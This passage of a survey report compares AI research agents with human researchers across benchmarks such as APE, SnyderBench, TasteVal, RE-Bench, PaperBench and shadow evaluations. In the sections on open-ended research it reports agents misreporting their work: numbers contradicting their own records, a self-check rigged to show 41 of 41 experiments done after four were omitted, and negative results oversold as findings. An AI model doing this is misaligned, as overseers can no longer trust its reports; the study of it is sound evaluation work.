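False alarms alone probably don't account for the gap. If the verifier catches 99% of papers with a severe error, and only 10% of APE papers actually had one, it would have to wrongly find a severe error in about 83% of the rest. The AI papers of early 2026 therefore probably did contain serious errors more often than published papers do, but we can't tell from the two audits how much more often. Running the same verifier on both sets, with authorship hidden and experts checking a random sample of its findings, would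 give a much better estimate.

*Project APE* (2026), an entry in a catalogue of AI research systems, quotes the project's warning that its papers haven't been peer-reviewed and that nobody should base policy on them.

### Could the tournament track progress over years?

APE is closer to a sustained benchmark than most of the comparisons so far, because it can add new AI papers, human papers and contests at little cost. Its archive keeps the AI papers with their code and data, so a future judge could reassess the papers from 2026 alongside those from 2028. Outsiders already use it. In Digital Humanities Now's *Claude Code 35*, an analyst describes extracting 651 of the papers to investigate whether the agents p-hack by trying different analyses until one gives a significant result. However, the archive doesn't include the agent's own code or the tournament software, so outsiders can't rerun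 the whole process exactly.

The human papers come from two selective journals, so an AI paper could lose every contest and still be better than most papers that economists write. The present tournament can only show how far AI is from the top of the profession. Zampa suggests adding a wider range of human work, including unpublished and rejected papers, which would show where AI stands within the profession as a whole. The organisers would also need to add new human papers regularly, because future models may be trained on the current ones.

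The judge may already know some of the human papers, since economists often circulate working papers online long before publication. Hiding author names won't make the comparison blind if the judge recognizes a paper as influential work. More generally, a language model that grades research may share the writers' blind spots. APE could at least have economists judge a random sample of the same pairs each year and report how often they agree with the model. It could also report each paper's errors alongside its rating, so that a well-written paper with a false headline result wouldn't count as a success. Error checks are becoming affordable. Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott found that the lowest price of catching half the errors in their benchmark fell roughly 90-fold in a year.

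New entries are needed soon, because the existing ones are already old by AI standards. In August 2026 Jason Furman built Paperwright, a system in which Claude writes a paper from a prompt, often a single line, with no further human help. *AI-Generated Economics Papers* (Furman, 2026) includes five of these papers. One of them, a 65-page paper on data centres in 182 US counties, found no detectable change in household electricity prices in the six years after a county's first data centre opened. Furman warns that nobody has verified the papers and that they may contain mistakes. They could well be better than APE's, but no one has entered them in a contest with human papers or put them through the same audit.

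## Can AI choose questions, design studies and predict results as well as researchers do?

Li rated the ideas behind APE's papers well below those behind published papers, but did so only after APE's papers were finished. Other tests from 2026 directly assess the judgements researchers make before they analyse any data. Graders now often prefer the newest models' study designs to those of experts. The models usually do worse at choosing a question, but this result is hard to interpret because graders agree so little about how good the questions are. AI predictions of study results are fairly accurate, but people have rarely predicted the results of the same studies.

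### A contest with one political scientist

*Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?* (Hall and Myers, 2026) describes SnyderBench, named after Hall's former advisor James Snyder, who studies American politics with the methods of economics. Hall and Myers asked 19 OpenAI and Anthropic models, from GPT-3.5 to Fable 5.2, to propose a study of American politics that paired an important causal question with a design that could answer it. Each model tried 15 times, which produced more than 260 usable proposals in total.

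Graders then compared each AI proposal with a condensed version of one of Snyder's highly cited papers, without knowing which was which. Some graders were language models and others were PhD candidates in American politics. They chose the design that would more convincingly answer its own question, and then the proposal that would teach them more about something important. For the second choice they had to imagine that nobody knew the answers yet, because many of Snyder's papers are decades old. (Hall and Myers also give this instruction the opposite way round, apparently by mistake.)

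GPT-4 won only 9% of its design contests. The early models tended to compare states that had adopted a policy with states that hadn't, which can't separate the policy's effect from other differences between the states. From January 2026, almost all new models won more often than they lost. They had started to look for natural experiments, in which an accident of law or timing decides who gets a policy. GPT-6.2 Astra won 93% of its design contests, according to a Chinese news report by 杨 (2026), *测试揭示 AI 科研能力分化*.

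The models did much worse on the choice of question. 杨 reports that no model from before 2026 and no OpenAI model from 2026 won more than half of these contests. Only Anthropic's Fable 5.1 was significantly better than Snyder. That may be luck, because if all 19 models were exactly as good as Snyder, there would be up to about a 38% chance that at least one would look significantly better. The next version, Fable 5.2, did not repeat the result.

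The comparison probably makes the AI designs look better than they are. Snyder had to carry out each study with data that existed, while a model only had to describe one. A proposal can rely on a natural experiment that seems ideal but affected too few people to study. Natural experiments are also much more common in political science than they were when Snyder's older papers appeared, so the comparison partly measures the models against the methods of an earlier period.

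The comparison is probably too hard a test of how well the models choose questions. A paper usually becomes highly cited because other researchers care about its question, so the models' questions were compared with the most successful ones from one very successful career. The models were also given summaries of 22 of Snyder's papers as examples of good taste, which may have led them to write imitations that looked less original than Snyder's own work.

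Hall and Myers deliberately chose human graders who didn't know Snyder's work well, which helped keep the comparison blind. But these graders were PhD candidates, who have had more training in judging designs than experience seeing which questions turn out to matter. The AI graders, like APE's judge, may have been trained on the published papers.

### When graders disagree

The human graders did not consistently agree on which questions were better. Hall and Myers suggest two explanations for the models' poor results. The models may not have learned what makes a political question important. Alternatively, question quality may not be a meaningful concept in this field, and people may value a question partly because a person asked it.

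The second explanation doesn't fit the results very well. The graders didn't know who had written each proposal, so they could hardly have favored the human author's on that basis. If they had chosen at random, every model would have won about half its contests, but most lost more than they won.

Low agreement between graders is compatible with a real difference, so it doesn't show on its own that there is nothing for a model to learn. Suppose every grader has a 60% chance of preferring Snyder's question in any pair. Two graders will then agree only 52% of the time (0.6² + 0.4²), compared with 50% if they chose at random. Snyder's questions will still win 60% of the comparisons, and with enough pairs that lead will be statistically significant. The lead may, however, reflect a slight shared preference for something other than importance, such as a familiar style, and the AI graders may account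 for much of it.

In *TASTE* (2026), Baig, Joren and Benton tried to reduce this kind of disagreement. Ten AI safety researchers scored 135 AI-written research proposals, with four researchers scoring each one. At first, two researchers agreed on which of two proposals was better only 53% of the time. After they discussed their scores in pairs and revised them, agreement rose to 68% among judgements held with strong confidence.

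Discussion can correct some causes of disagreement. Baig and colleagues attribute 17% of the disagreements to someone misreading a proposal and 9% to someone not knowing about earlier work. But even careful readers can continue to disagree because they have different expectations, for example about how well a technique would generalise, or because they give different weight to importance, novelty and tractability. Different expectations accounted for 23% of the disagreements and different weightings for 21%.

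Agreement limits how high any score can go. Suppose each pair has a better proposal, and each grader independently identifies it with probability p. Two graders then agree with probability

p² + (1 − p)²

If two graders each independently pick the better option in a pair 80% of the time, they agree on 68% of pairs. Even a perfect judge would then match a single grader's answers only 80% of the time. If the graders agree on only 53% of pairs, each picks the better option about 62% of the time. A perfect judge would then score only about 12 percentage points above a coin flip, and a benchmark would need a very large number of pairs to rank models within that range.

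The final TASTE benchmark has 92 pairs for which a confident researcher's scores differed by at least two points out of five. Other researchers agreed with those preferences an estimated 77% of the time. Fable 5 agreed 60% of the time, and no other model did clearly better than chance. So in August 2026 models were well behind people, at least on pairs with a fairly clear winner. The benchmark excludes close calls, for which a funder or supervisor would most want a second opinion.

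### Comparing ideas with later research

Benchmarks can avoid relying on graders' preferences by comparing AI's choices with what researchers did next. *IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) gave AI agents the literature up to the end of 2025 in four areas of computer science, and the agents wrote more than 90,000 proposals. A language model then checked whether the proposals shared a problem, motivation, approach, research plan and type of contribution with papers that researchers in those areas published between January and August 2026.

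Human papers don't match each other closely either. In machine learning systems, the 2026 papers shared only about 14% of these elements with other 2026 papers, with rarer matches weighted more heavily. Across the four areas, the AI proposals averaged 18% of the human level on ideas and 26% on cited literature. They matched the human papers far more often on problems and motivations than on approaches and plans, which is roughly the reverse of the SnyderBench result. The difference may come from the fields or from the measure, since a design can be excellent without resembling anything people went on to do.

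An unmatched idea could also be ahead of its time, so Zhong and colleagues asked experts to review proposals and papers without knowing who had written them. The AI proposals trailed the human work most on expected success, and those that no human paper matched did worst, so most of the unmatched ideas were probably just weaker. However, the human researchers had an advantage because many of them must have started their projects in 2025, with early results and conversations that were not in the published literature the agents had.

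*Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas* (2026) likewise found that AI ideas cover a much narrower range than human ones. *LLMs don't have superhuman research taste* introduced TastyBench, which measures research taste by how quickly papers gain citations. This avoids disputes about which papers are important, but it favours work that others can quickly reuse.

### Designing a study for a given question

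Study designs are easier to compare when everyone starts with the same question. *AI's Capability in Assisting Scientific Research in Physics, Astrophysics, and Cosmology II*, by Liu, Krishnaraj and colleagues, reports such a comparison at Kavli IPMU, a physics and mathematics institute in Japan. Experts supplied the title, background and goal of eight projects. For each project, a graduate student or postdoc who worked on the topic wrote a one-page plan, and so did ChatGPT, Claude and DeepSeek.

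Four researchers gave each of the 32 plans a score out of five without knowing who had written it. The human plans averaged 3.52 and the AI plans 3.51. With only eight human plans and reviewers who often disagreed, the study could easily have missed a difference of a few tenths of a point. Still, the AI plans came from single attempts by mid-2025 models, mostly on free or cheap accounts, so the result is quite favourable to AI.

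Two newer models, Claude Opus 4.8 and ChatGPT Pro 5.5, scored the AI plans about one point higher than the human ones. They also correctly identified whether a person or an AI had written each plan, while human reviewers did so for 79% of the AI plans and 72% of the human ones. Removing the names therefore doesn't make a comparison blind for an AI grader, which is a reason for caution about SnyderBench. However, SnyderBench's human graders also preferred the newest models' designs, and a general bias towards AI writing should have helped the models on the choice of question too.

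The best way to judge an experimental design is to run it. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) presents the research group P-Zero's measure of "experimental research taste". A model or a human expert receives a machine-learning problem, proposes an experiment, reads the results and proposes the next one. One example task is to choose the best 500 million tokens (words or parts of words) of training text from a pool of about 5 billion. A separate AI, Opus 4.8, writes and runs the code for both people and models, so coding skill should matter little. Each attempt can use up to 40 hours on one H100, a powerful AI chip.

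Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts for eight tasks, with at least two experts per task, and used the best human attempt on each task as the baseline. The experts could not use AI to design experiments or interpret results. The main measure is the compute multiplier. If the expert needs 40 hours of chip time to reach a score and the model needs 20, the model's multiplier is 2. Opus 5.5 had the highest multiplier, 2.3 (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). Its attempts cost an average of $282, compared with $9,123 for the experts' attempts.

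The best models' multiplier has doubled about every 3.0 months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that. But their final scores relative to the experts' have doubled only every 14.6 months, with no sign of acceleration. The multiplier can grow faster than the scores because progress slows late in a run, when a small gain in score takes many hours. Suppose the expert scores 0.9 after 20 hours and 1.0 after 40. A model that scores 1.0 after 20 hours is only 11% ahead at that point, but its multiplier is 2 because the expert took twice as long to reach the same score. The three-month figure therefore doesn't mean that AI's research ability doubles every three months.

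Hall and Myers cite P-Zero's result as evidence about AI's ability to direct its own research, but TasteVal gives the model its problem and usually a clear score to improve. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four tasks, Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54, though with so few tasks the drop isn't statistically significant. An AI reviewer also examined 540 of the models' final submissions and found none with a major component that was new to the literature. It found none among the experts' submissions either, so 40 hours on one chip may be too little for invention.

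The experts were still better than Fable 5.1 at deciding whether a result was real. Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment, while the strongest experts began by measuring how much scores varied between identical runs and ignored any later improvement smaller than that.

### Predicting what a study will find

Predictions don't need a grader, because the study's result shows who was right. Suppose a forecaster gives each of five training programmes an 80% chance of raising earnings, and four of them do. The forecaster is well calibrated, because events given an 80% chance happened 80% of the time. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't:

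(4 × 0.2² + 0.8²) / 5 = 0.16

Lower Brier scores are better, and answering 50% every time scores 0.25. A forecaster who gave 95% to the four successes and 20% to the failure would score 0.01. The score therefore also rewards telling successes from failures, which good calibration alone doesn't require.

Small differences in Brier scores can depend on how researchers process the forecasts. *AI forecasting in 2026* describes a test on 177 past questions in which an AI system scored 0.0934 and a human crowd 0.0952 (lower is better). Before the researchers rescaled its probabilities, the AI scored 0.0999, worse than the crowd. Tests on past questions can also leak the answers, for example through a web page written after the event.

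Live contests avoid that problem. *FutureEval spring results* reports that ten professional forecasters finished ahead of the best bots in a contest held in spring 2026. In July, however, the Forecasting Research Institute concluded that AI had probably matched the best human forecasters on the institute's own test. Both contests were about world events such as company deliveries and elections, where following the news helps. Predicting a study's result depends more on understanding how people or computer systems respond to a change.

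Early tests of predicting study results favoured AI. In *Predicting results of social science experiments using large language models* (2024), Hewitt and colleagues had GPT-4 simulate people's responses to survey experiments. Its predictions had a correlation of 0.90 with the results of unpublished studies, which could not have been in its training data. Overall, it did at least as well as human forecasters. But a correlation can be high even when the predicted effects are the wrong size. It would still be perfect if every predicted effect were twice the true one.

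In BrainBench, a neuroscience test also from 2024, models and experts had to pick the real abstract from two versions with different results. The models were right 81% of the time and the experts 63%. Wen and colleagues (2025) tested how well models and experts could predict which of two AI research ideas would work better. A specially trained model was right 64% of the time on a set of language-processing ideas, compared with 49% for human experts, but ordinary models did no better than chance.

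Newer tests cover harder predictions. In *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?*, Vivalt (2026) gave models the registered plans of economics studies and asked how large the effects would be. The 1,459 questions come from 36 papers, nearly all of which report randomized experiments. The results first became public in 2026, after the models' training data ended. The table covers the 862 questions from papers released since May. Errors are in squared standard deviations of the outcome.

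| Forecast | Mean squared error |
|---|---|
| No effect, every time | 0.040 |
| Average effect in the other papers | 0.035 |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.030 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.023 |
| Opus 4.6 | 0.023 |
| Opus 4.8 | 0.023 |
| Fable 5 | 0.024 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.021 |

GPT-6 Astra's median error was 0.053 standard deviations. For yearly earnings with a standard deviation of $10,000, that is an error of $530. The models after GPT-5.1 differ little, partly because the studies' results contain sampling error that no forecaster can predict. The models were also fairly well calibrated. Vivalt asked for ranges that should contain the result 80% of the time, and the models' ranges contained it 75% to 83% of the time, except for GPT-5.1's, which contained it 65% of the time. These studies had unusually detailed plans, which may have made their results easier to forecast.

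Models can also predict the results of machine-learning experiments, though less precisely. In *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?*, Bansal, Pareja and colleagues (2026) collected 288 AI-generated ideas for changing a machine-learning program and asked five models to predict the new score. The best model, Opus 5.5, correctly predicted the direction of the change for 82% of the ideas, but its predictions and the actual changes shared only about half their variance. All five models underestimated large changes.

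In a similar test, Jaffe and Sherburn asked models to predict the scores of 1,173 experiments from TasteVal. The best models have closed about half the gap between the error of a naive guess (the previous score) and the lowest error that random variation allows. At the current rate, they would not close 90% of the gap until October 2030. Better prediction therefore probably explains only part of the rapid rise in the compute multiplier.

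None of these 2026 tests of predicting study results asked people to make the same predictions. The best evidence on human forecasts comes from *Forecasting Social Science*, in which DellaVigna and Vivalt analyse 53,298 forecasts for 100 projects on the Social Science Prediction Platform. People overestimated effects on average, but their average forecast was quite informative. These forecasts covered different studies, so their errors can't be compared directly with GPT-6 Astra's. The platform already collects human forecasts, so adding an AI forecast for each new project before its results are known would allow a direct comparison at little extra cost.

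## How do AI agents compare with human researchers in machine-learning experiments?

Researchers have compared agents with people on the same machine-learning tasks, giving both the same number of hours. In 2024, agents did better than people only when time was short. As of late 2026, agents usually match or beat skilled people on tasks that are scored automatically. On open research questions, agents can handle the engineering, but experts still reject the results. This includes results from the newest models, although they report their work more honestly than older ones did.

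Machine learning has the most direct comparisons between AI agents and human researchers, for practical reasons. The experiments run on a computer, so they don't require recruiting survey respondents or waiting five years to measure trainees' earnings. Many tasks produce a number, such as a program's running time or a model's error rate on new data, which a script can compute the same way whether a person or an AI agent did the work. An expert can make real progress on such a task in a day, so organisers can afford to hire dozens of experts.

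### Who leads depends on the time allowed

Wijk and colleagues (2024), in *RE-Bench*, gave people and agents seven machine-learning engineering tasks, such as making a training script run faster. Each task came with a working but poor starting solution. METR, which built the benchmark, also had a strong reference solution for each one. The raw scores were in different units, so Wijk and colleagues put them on a common scale:

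normalised score = (score − starting score) / (reference score − starting score)

Suppose the starting solution has an error of 2.0 and the reference solution has an error of 1.5. A solution that reduces the error to 1.6 scores (1.6 − 2.0) / (1.5 − 2.0) = 0.8. A solution that matches the reference scores 1, and a better one scores more than 1.

Sixty-one experts made 71 eight-hour attempts. They improved on the starting solution in 82% of them and matched or beat the reference solution in 24%. Wijk and colleagues compared people and agents at several time budgets. An agent could divide its budget into many short attempts and keep the best one. The human result for 32 hours is also the best of several eight-hour attempts, so it doesn't show what one person could do with 32 hours.

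*PaperBench*, by Starace and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI, found a similar pattern on a different task. The table shows both.

| Benchmark | Time budget | Who led |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | 2 hours | Best agents, with about four times the human score |
| RE-Bench | 8 hours | People, narrowly |
| RE-Bench | 32 hours | People, with about twice the best agent's score |
| PaperBench (three papers) | Up to about 24 hours | OpenAI's o1 |
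| PaperBench (three papers) | 48 hours | People, by 41.4% to 26.6% |

The agents wrote and tested code much faster than people but gained little from extra time, while people kept improving. If Wijk and colleagues had used only one time budget, they could have reported that AI was four times as good as experts or half as good, depending on the budget. A long-running benchmark therefore needs scores at several budgets, because AI may overtake people at a two-hour budget years before it does at a one-week budget.

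In PaperBench, agents must rebuild the experiments in 20 papers from ICML 2024, a leading machine-learning conference, without the original code. Starace and colleagues worked with the papers' authors to write rubrics that split the 20 replications into 8,316 small requirements. An LLM judge marks each requirement as met or not, and the score is a weighted average of these results. An agent that implements the method correctly but never gets the experiments to run still earns partial credit.

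The best agent scored 21.0% across all 20 papers. The human baseline of 41.4% covers only three of them, so the two scores aren't comparable. People who had or were studying for a PhD in machine learning attempted each of the three papers, and the 41.4% is based on the best of three attempts after 48 hours of work. It therefore represents a good human result more than a typical one.

In *AIRS-Bench*, Lupidi and colleagues (2026) compared agents with the best published result on each of 20 tasks from recent machine-learning papers. The agents beat that result on four tasks and fell short on 16. Using published results is cheaper than hiring people to do the tasks, but it doesn't show how agents compare with humans given a particular amount of time, because a published result may have taken a team months or may build on years of other people's attempts.

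### Agents now make better use of long runs

Human researchers have mostly lost their lead over AI agents on scored tasks. In METR's report of 20 November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues found that models usually match or beat the skilled people METR tested on its coding and optimisation tasks. The best model also scored higher than P-Zero's experts on P-Zero's measure of experimental taste.

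Agents have also become better at using extra time. *NanoGPT Speedrun Frontier*, from the AI company Prime Intellect, covers 153 runs by 18 models on a version of the nanoGPT speedrun, an open contest to train a small language model to a set quality in as few training steps as possible. The scores imply a starting point of 3,290 steps and a human record of 2,600. Anthropic's Fable 5 got down to 3,010 steps after one day, which closed about 41% of that gap. By the end of an 8.7-day run, it had reached 2,726 steps and closed 82%.

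No model on that list had matched the human record. This does not necessarily contradict METR's finding, because the record combines the ideas of everyone who has entered the contest, while METR's comparison is with individuals working for a limited time. People may also have improved the record since an earlier Prime Intellect experiment, in which agents reportedly beat its human baseline.

Human researchers also improve when they get better tools. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot experiment in which people had eight hours of active working time to speed up a script that fine-tunes a model. METR randomly assigned them to use either Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what people with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, which makes them 1.8 times as fast. Everyone had an AI model, so the pilot can't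 show how much faster they were than people working without AI. Organisers could track AI-assisted researchers over the years by keeping the task fixed and changing the model.

### Six days with an unpublished question

All of these tasks specify what the agent should improve. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested agents without that guidance, using what they call a shadow evaluation. An agent gets the central question of a paper that isn't public yet, and the paper's authors grade its answer as they would a conference submission.

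A shadow evaluation avoids some problems with sending AI papers to a conference for blind review. A developer can submit many papers and report only the one that gets in, and the reviews are unreliable. When NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, had two committees assess the same papers, the committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions. In a shadow evaluation, the graders have spent months on the same question as the agent, and the agent can't find their answer online.

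Kirgis and colleagues used two papers submitted to NeurIPS 2026. One was about the structure of the personas that language models adopt and how to control them. The other was about building a detector that warns when a tabular model's input data have shifted (a tabular model makes predictions from spreadsheet-like data). Claude Opus 4.8, running in the OpenClaw scaffold, had six days for each paper's research question, $3,000 to spend on its own processing, a separate budget for AI chips, and full access to the web.

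The agents did the engineering almost entirely by themselves. They reviewed the literature, fixed crashing machines, ran hundreds of experiments and produced complete papers. Nine of the eleven collaborators who answered a question about this beforehand expected the agents to get stuck in errors they couldn't fix. The only such error was a bug in OpenClaw, which Kirgis and colleagues had to repair.

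But on the conference's six-point scale, the authors gave the personas paper a 2 and the detector paper a 1, both clear rejections. They thought the agents' first hypotheses were reasonable and close to their own early ideas. The work went wrong after that, and Kirgis and colleagues identify five reasons in the logs:

- The agents had poor judgement about what makes research publishable. They rejected promising hypotheses after small tests on synthetic or hand-picked data, then presented the negative results as substantial findings.
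- They responded uncreatively to flaws in their designs. Their own AI reviewer never accepted a draft in about fifteen rounds of revision and raised many of the same problems as the human graders. The agents mostly added caveats and narrowed their claims. They also gave too much weight to a more lenient outside AI reviewer, which had recommended accepting early drafts.
- They didn't backtrack from dead ends. The detector agent had ruled out six approaches within fourteen hours. It then spent the rest of its time arguing that no such detector could exist.
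- They managed their resources badly. Both agents left more than half of the $3,000 unspent, and one declared its paper finished seven hours before the deadline.
- They drifted away from their instructions. The personas agent planned 42 hours of exploration and settled on a method after five. Both papers broke the nine-page limit, which would have been enough for NeurIPS to reject them without review.

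Kirgis and colleagues repeated the detector experiment with GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, OpenAI's own scaffold, to check whether OpenClaw had caused the poor results. The new agent improved on the earlier run by finding a real dataset with the right kind of shift, but its experiments were still too small and it contributed nothing new. It also had the opposite budget problem, spending the whole $3,000 in just over two days with nearly 100 hours left.

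### How much can two papers show?

The two rejections are good evidence that these agents could fail badly at open-ended research, but two attempts are too few to show how often. If agents produced acceptable papers 30% of the time, both attempts would still fail 49% of the time. The similar failures in the logs are more informative than the number of rejections, though Kirgis and colleagues had to interpret the logs too. Some of them attribute the failures to faulty reasoning or to the agents sticking to an early conclusion, not to a lack of creativity.

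The graders knew that AI had written the papers and had already answered the questions in their own way. That could have lowered the scores, but probably not enough to give a good paper a 1. Some of the core team are also known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself at runaway speed. They disclosed this, surveyed collaborators before sharing any results, and released reviews and logs so that others could check their interpretation.

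Parts of the setup may also have contributed to the failures. The OpenClaw bug forced 14 restarts in the detector run and five in the personas run. The agent lost some of its accumulated context each time, which could easily make it forget instructions. Kirgis and colleagues doubt that this mattered much, because the run with more restarts had the same problems as the other, but they compared only two runs. The agents also had to submit a paper whatever they found, which may have pushed the detector agent towards a negative result.

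No human researcher worked under the same limits as the agents, which is the biggest gap in comparing AI with people. The original authors took months and used far more computing power. A PhD student given six days and a nine-page limit might also score a 2, and NeurIPS rejects most papers that people submit. The agents' work was well below the conference's standard, but the experiment doesn't show how far it was below what a person could have done in the same time.

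### Have newer models changed this?

*Into the Unknown* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, October 2026) is a larger test that includes newer models. The researchers asked scientists, nearly all of them current or former staff of US national laboratories, to suggest follow-ups to their own papers that nobody had done. The 15 problems come from quantum computing, plasma physics, chemistry, materials science and related fields, and agents can do all the work in code. About half are exploratory, such as finding the conditions under which a theory fails, so the agent has to decide which experiment would answer the question.

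Each scientist also specified what a successful follow-up had to achieve. Lee and colleagues turned these requirements into two rubrics, one for the scientific work and one for integrity, which the agents could see in full beforehand. A valid paper has to be honest, complete and good enough for the scientist, and it has to pass every item in both rubrics.

None of the 135 papers from nine agents was valid, and 114 failed on integrity, for example because the numbers contradicted the agent's own records. Newer models did much better on that part:

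| Agent's model | Papers passing every integrity item | Integrity items passed | Scientific rubric items passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0 of 15 | 65% | 60% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0 of 15 | 60% | 67% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 of 15 | 67% | 71% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6 of 15 | 89% | 75% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4 of 15 | 90% | 80% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 15 | 98% | 84% |

GPT-6 Astra was also the judge, so it graded its own papers. That could have helped it rank first, but doesn't easily explain why Opus 5.5 did so much better than Opus 5.

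The improvement is less clear in the scientific results. GPT-6 Astra and Opus 5.5 each missed at least one of the scientist's targets in nine of their 15 papers, while GPT-5.6 Sol did so in six. With only 15 papers per model, these differences could be due to chance, but they don't suggest that the newest models reached the targets more often.

The score of zero makes the agents look worse than they were, because a paper fails if it misses a single item. If a rubric had 20 independent items, an agent that passed each one 84% of the time would pass all of them only about 3% of the time. Some items were also requirements that many human papers would fail. In 128 of the 135 submissions, the agent didn't supply adequate files or records, such as a timestamped plan or separate training logs for each run. No human team has tried these problems under the same rules, so we don't know how many valid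 papers one would produce. Still, 83 submissions missed the scientific targets, which is a more serious failure than poor record-keeping.

Lee and colleagues also read the logs of 64 submissions and found some of the same behaviour that Kirgis and colleagues had. In 58 of them, the agent checked its own work too leniently. Fable 5, for example, planned a set of experiments, left four out of the launch program, and then checked for completion against that program's list, so the check reported 41 out of 41. In 34 submissions, the agent recognised that it had missed a requirement and reported the shortfall when it could have tried to fix it.

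The agents had no time limit, and Lee and colleagues restarted them up to five times if their work was incomplete. Longer runs by the same agent were not associated with better papers, whereas Fable 5 made steady progress on the speedrun. Agents may have spent longer on the harder problems, so this isn't a controlled comparison.

There is less evidence on the latest models, but it points the same way. METR (2026) summarizes tests of Claude Mythos 5.2 before its release. The evaluators judged the model substantially better than Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable answers, but thought it unlikely that it could fully automate AI research. Anthropic had a chance to edit that summary. METR's November report also includes tasks that require judgement. Models had to design new tests of AI, and METR's staff found none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot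 Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

Two studies from the research group Epoch AI reached similar conclusions. Owen (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, concludes that AI cannot yet do this, based on early evidence from a test called InnovationEval. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, gave six models tasks from Epoch's own work, and none met the standard Epoch expects of its employees.

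### Why the two kinds of results differ

An automatic score helps the agent as well as the grader. Suppose an agent has a 10% chance of finding a good solution on each attempt. If it makes 16 independent attempts and a script can identify the best one, the chance that it ends up with a good solution is

1 − 0.9¹⁶ ≈ 81%

Without the script, an agent that chose at random among its 16 attempts would be back at 10%. On an open question, the agent has to recognise good work for itself, so its speed advantage helps much less.

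That can't be the whole explanation, because the agents in the shadow evaluations had their own AI reviewer and didn't start again even when it kept rejecting their drafts. Training may be part of the reason. Newsroom America, summarising an article in *MIT Technology Review*, notes that reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful attempts, has driven the gains in coding and mathematics but is harder to use when success is ill-defined.

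Better ways of grading open-ended work could also improve the agents. *Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research* (Falck, Sabri and colleagues, 2026) tried this with 310 tasks from 100 papers in machine learning and other sciences. An agent is given a paper with one results figure blacked out and has 60 minutes and a seventh of an AI chip to reproduce it. The original experiment is often too large for these limits, so the agent must design a smaller version that still serves its purpose. An AI judge scores the result against a rubric that covers experimental design and integrity as well as the figure.

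Falck and colleagues used those scores to train Faraday, a small model with 27 billion parameters that uses GPT-5.5 for coding. Faraday beat both GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 on 73% of the machine-learning tasks, the kind it had trained on, and on 60% of tasks from other sciences. On the tasks from other sciences, its average score was 8% higher than that of GPT-5.5 working alone. Faraday was trained with the same kind of judge that graded it, so it may partly have learned to produce what that judge scores highly. Human experts also preferred its work, at least in cases where the judge had rated it higher. This suggests that training can improve some of the judgement the agents lacked, although reproducing a known figure is much easier than answering a new question.

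The human experts in that study only ranked the agents' work and did not attempt the tasks themselves. Agents did well on scored tasks mostly when compared with people who had a few hours, but did poorly on open questions when held to a standard for published work that takes people months to meet. Some of the difference between these results could therefore come from the different human comparisons. Paying a few PhD students to spend six days on the same unpublished questions, with the same budget and graders, would show how much.

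## Which humans should AI be measured against, and what counts as matching them?

An AI system can score below one group of researchers and above another, so benchmark organisers have to decide whom to test, for how long and with what tools before they see any scores. They also have to define a match in advance, because failing to find a difference between AI and people doesn't show that the two are equally good. Showing a close match, or a modest narrowing of the gap, requires far more participants than the 2024 games had.

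### How the choice of people changes the result

*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) proposes comparing AI with a representative sample of adults who have finished secondary school. This sample may suit a test of general reasoning, but most of those adults couldn't rerun a regression in Stata, so by that standard AI surpassed humans at empirical research long ago. *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (2026) warns that "human level" is even easier to reach if the population includes babies and people with age-related cognitive decline.

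For research tasks, the realistic choices are students, working researchers and leading specialists. A journal that pays graduate students to check replication packages should compare AI with graduate students. A funder that wants to know whether AI could lead a project should compare it with people who lead projects.

It also matters whether the human score is an average or a best result. *AgentDS Technical Report* (2026) describes a data-science contest in which the AI tool Julius AI scored 0.584 out of a possible 1 in healthcare. That put it around the middle of the field, but it was well below the top human teams in every subject. Someone could accurately report either that AI matched a typical team in healthcare or that it fell far short of the best.

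Some benchmarks, including *PaperBench* and TasteVal, base the human score on the best of several attempts. *PaperBench* also assigned people the papers they felt most confident about. Jaffe and Sherburn compared the best expert attempt with the average of six runs of each model. Suppose experts' scores are normally distributed with a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of 10. The best of three will then average about 58, so an AI system that scores 55 beats the typical expert but falls short of the baseline. Under the reporting standard *STREAM (ChemBio)*, developers should justify a human figure that is neither an average nor the same measure they used for the AI.

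Teams raise the standard in a similar way. If each researcher has a 30% chance of noticing a coding error, three who search independently and pool their findings have a 66% chance. An agent that finds half the errors would do better than any one of them but worse than the team.

A human baseline can leave out failed attempts. For *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), METR timed professionals with about five years' experience on average. Only 286 of their 558 attempts at the longer tasks (51%) succeeded, so an agent that completed 60% of such tasks would outperform them. If the baseline counted only successful human attempts, people would score 100% by definition, and the same agent would seem worse than them.

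Pay affects how hard people try and what they aim for. *ABC-Bench* (2026), a test of biology skills, paid experts $200 for each task they finished within a five-hour limit. This rewarded speed, since finishing in two hours earned $100 an hour and taking all five earned $40. Jaffe and Sherburn valued their experts' time at $119 an hour and also paid them to spend 4 to 16 hours reading about the field beforehand. The volunteers in the AI Replication Games became co-authors regardless of how well they did. These schemes probably produce different human scores even from equally able people. The time limit can also reverse the result. In RE-Bench, agents led at two hours and people led at 32.

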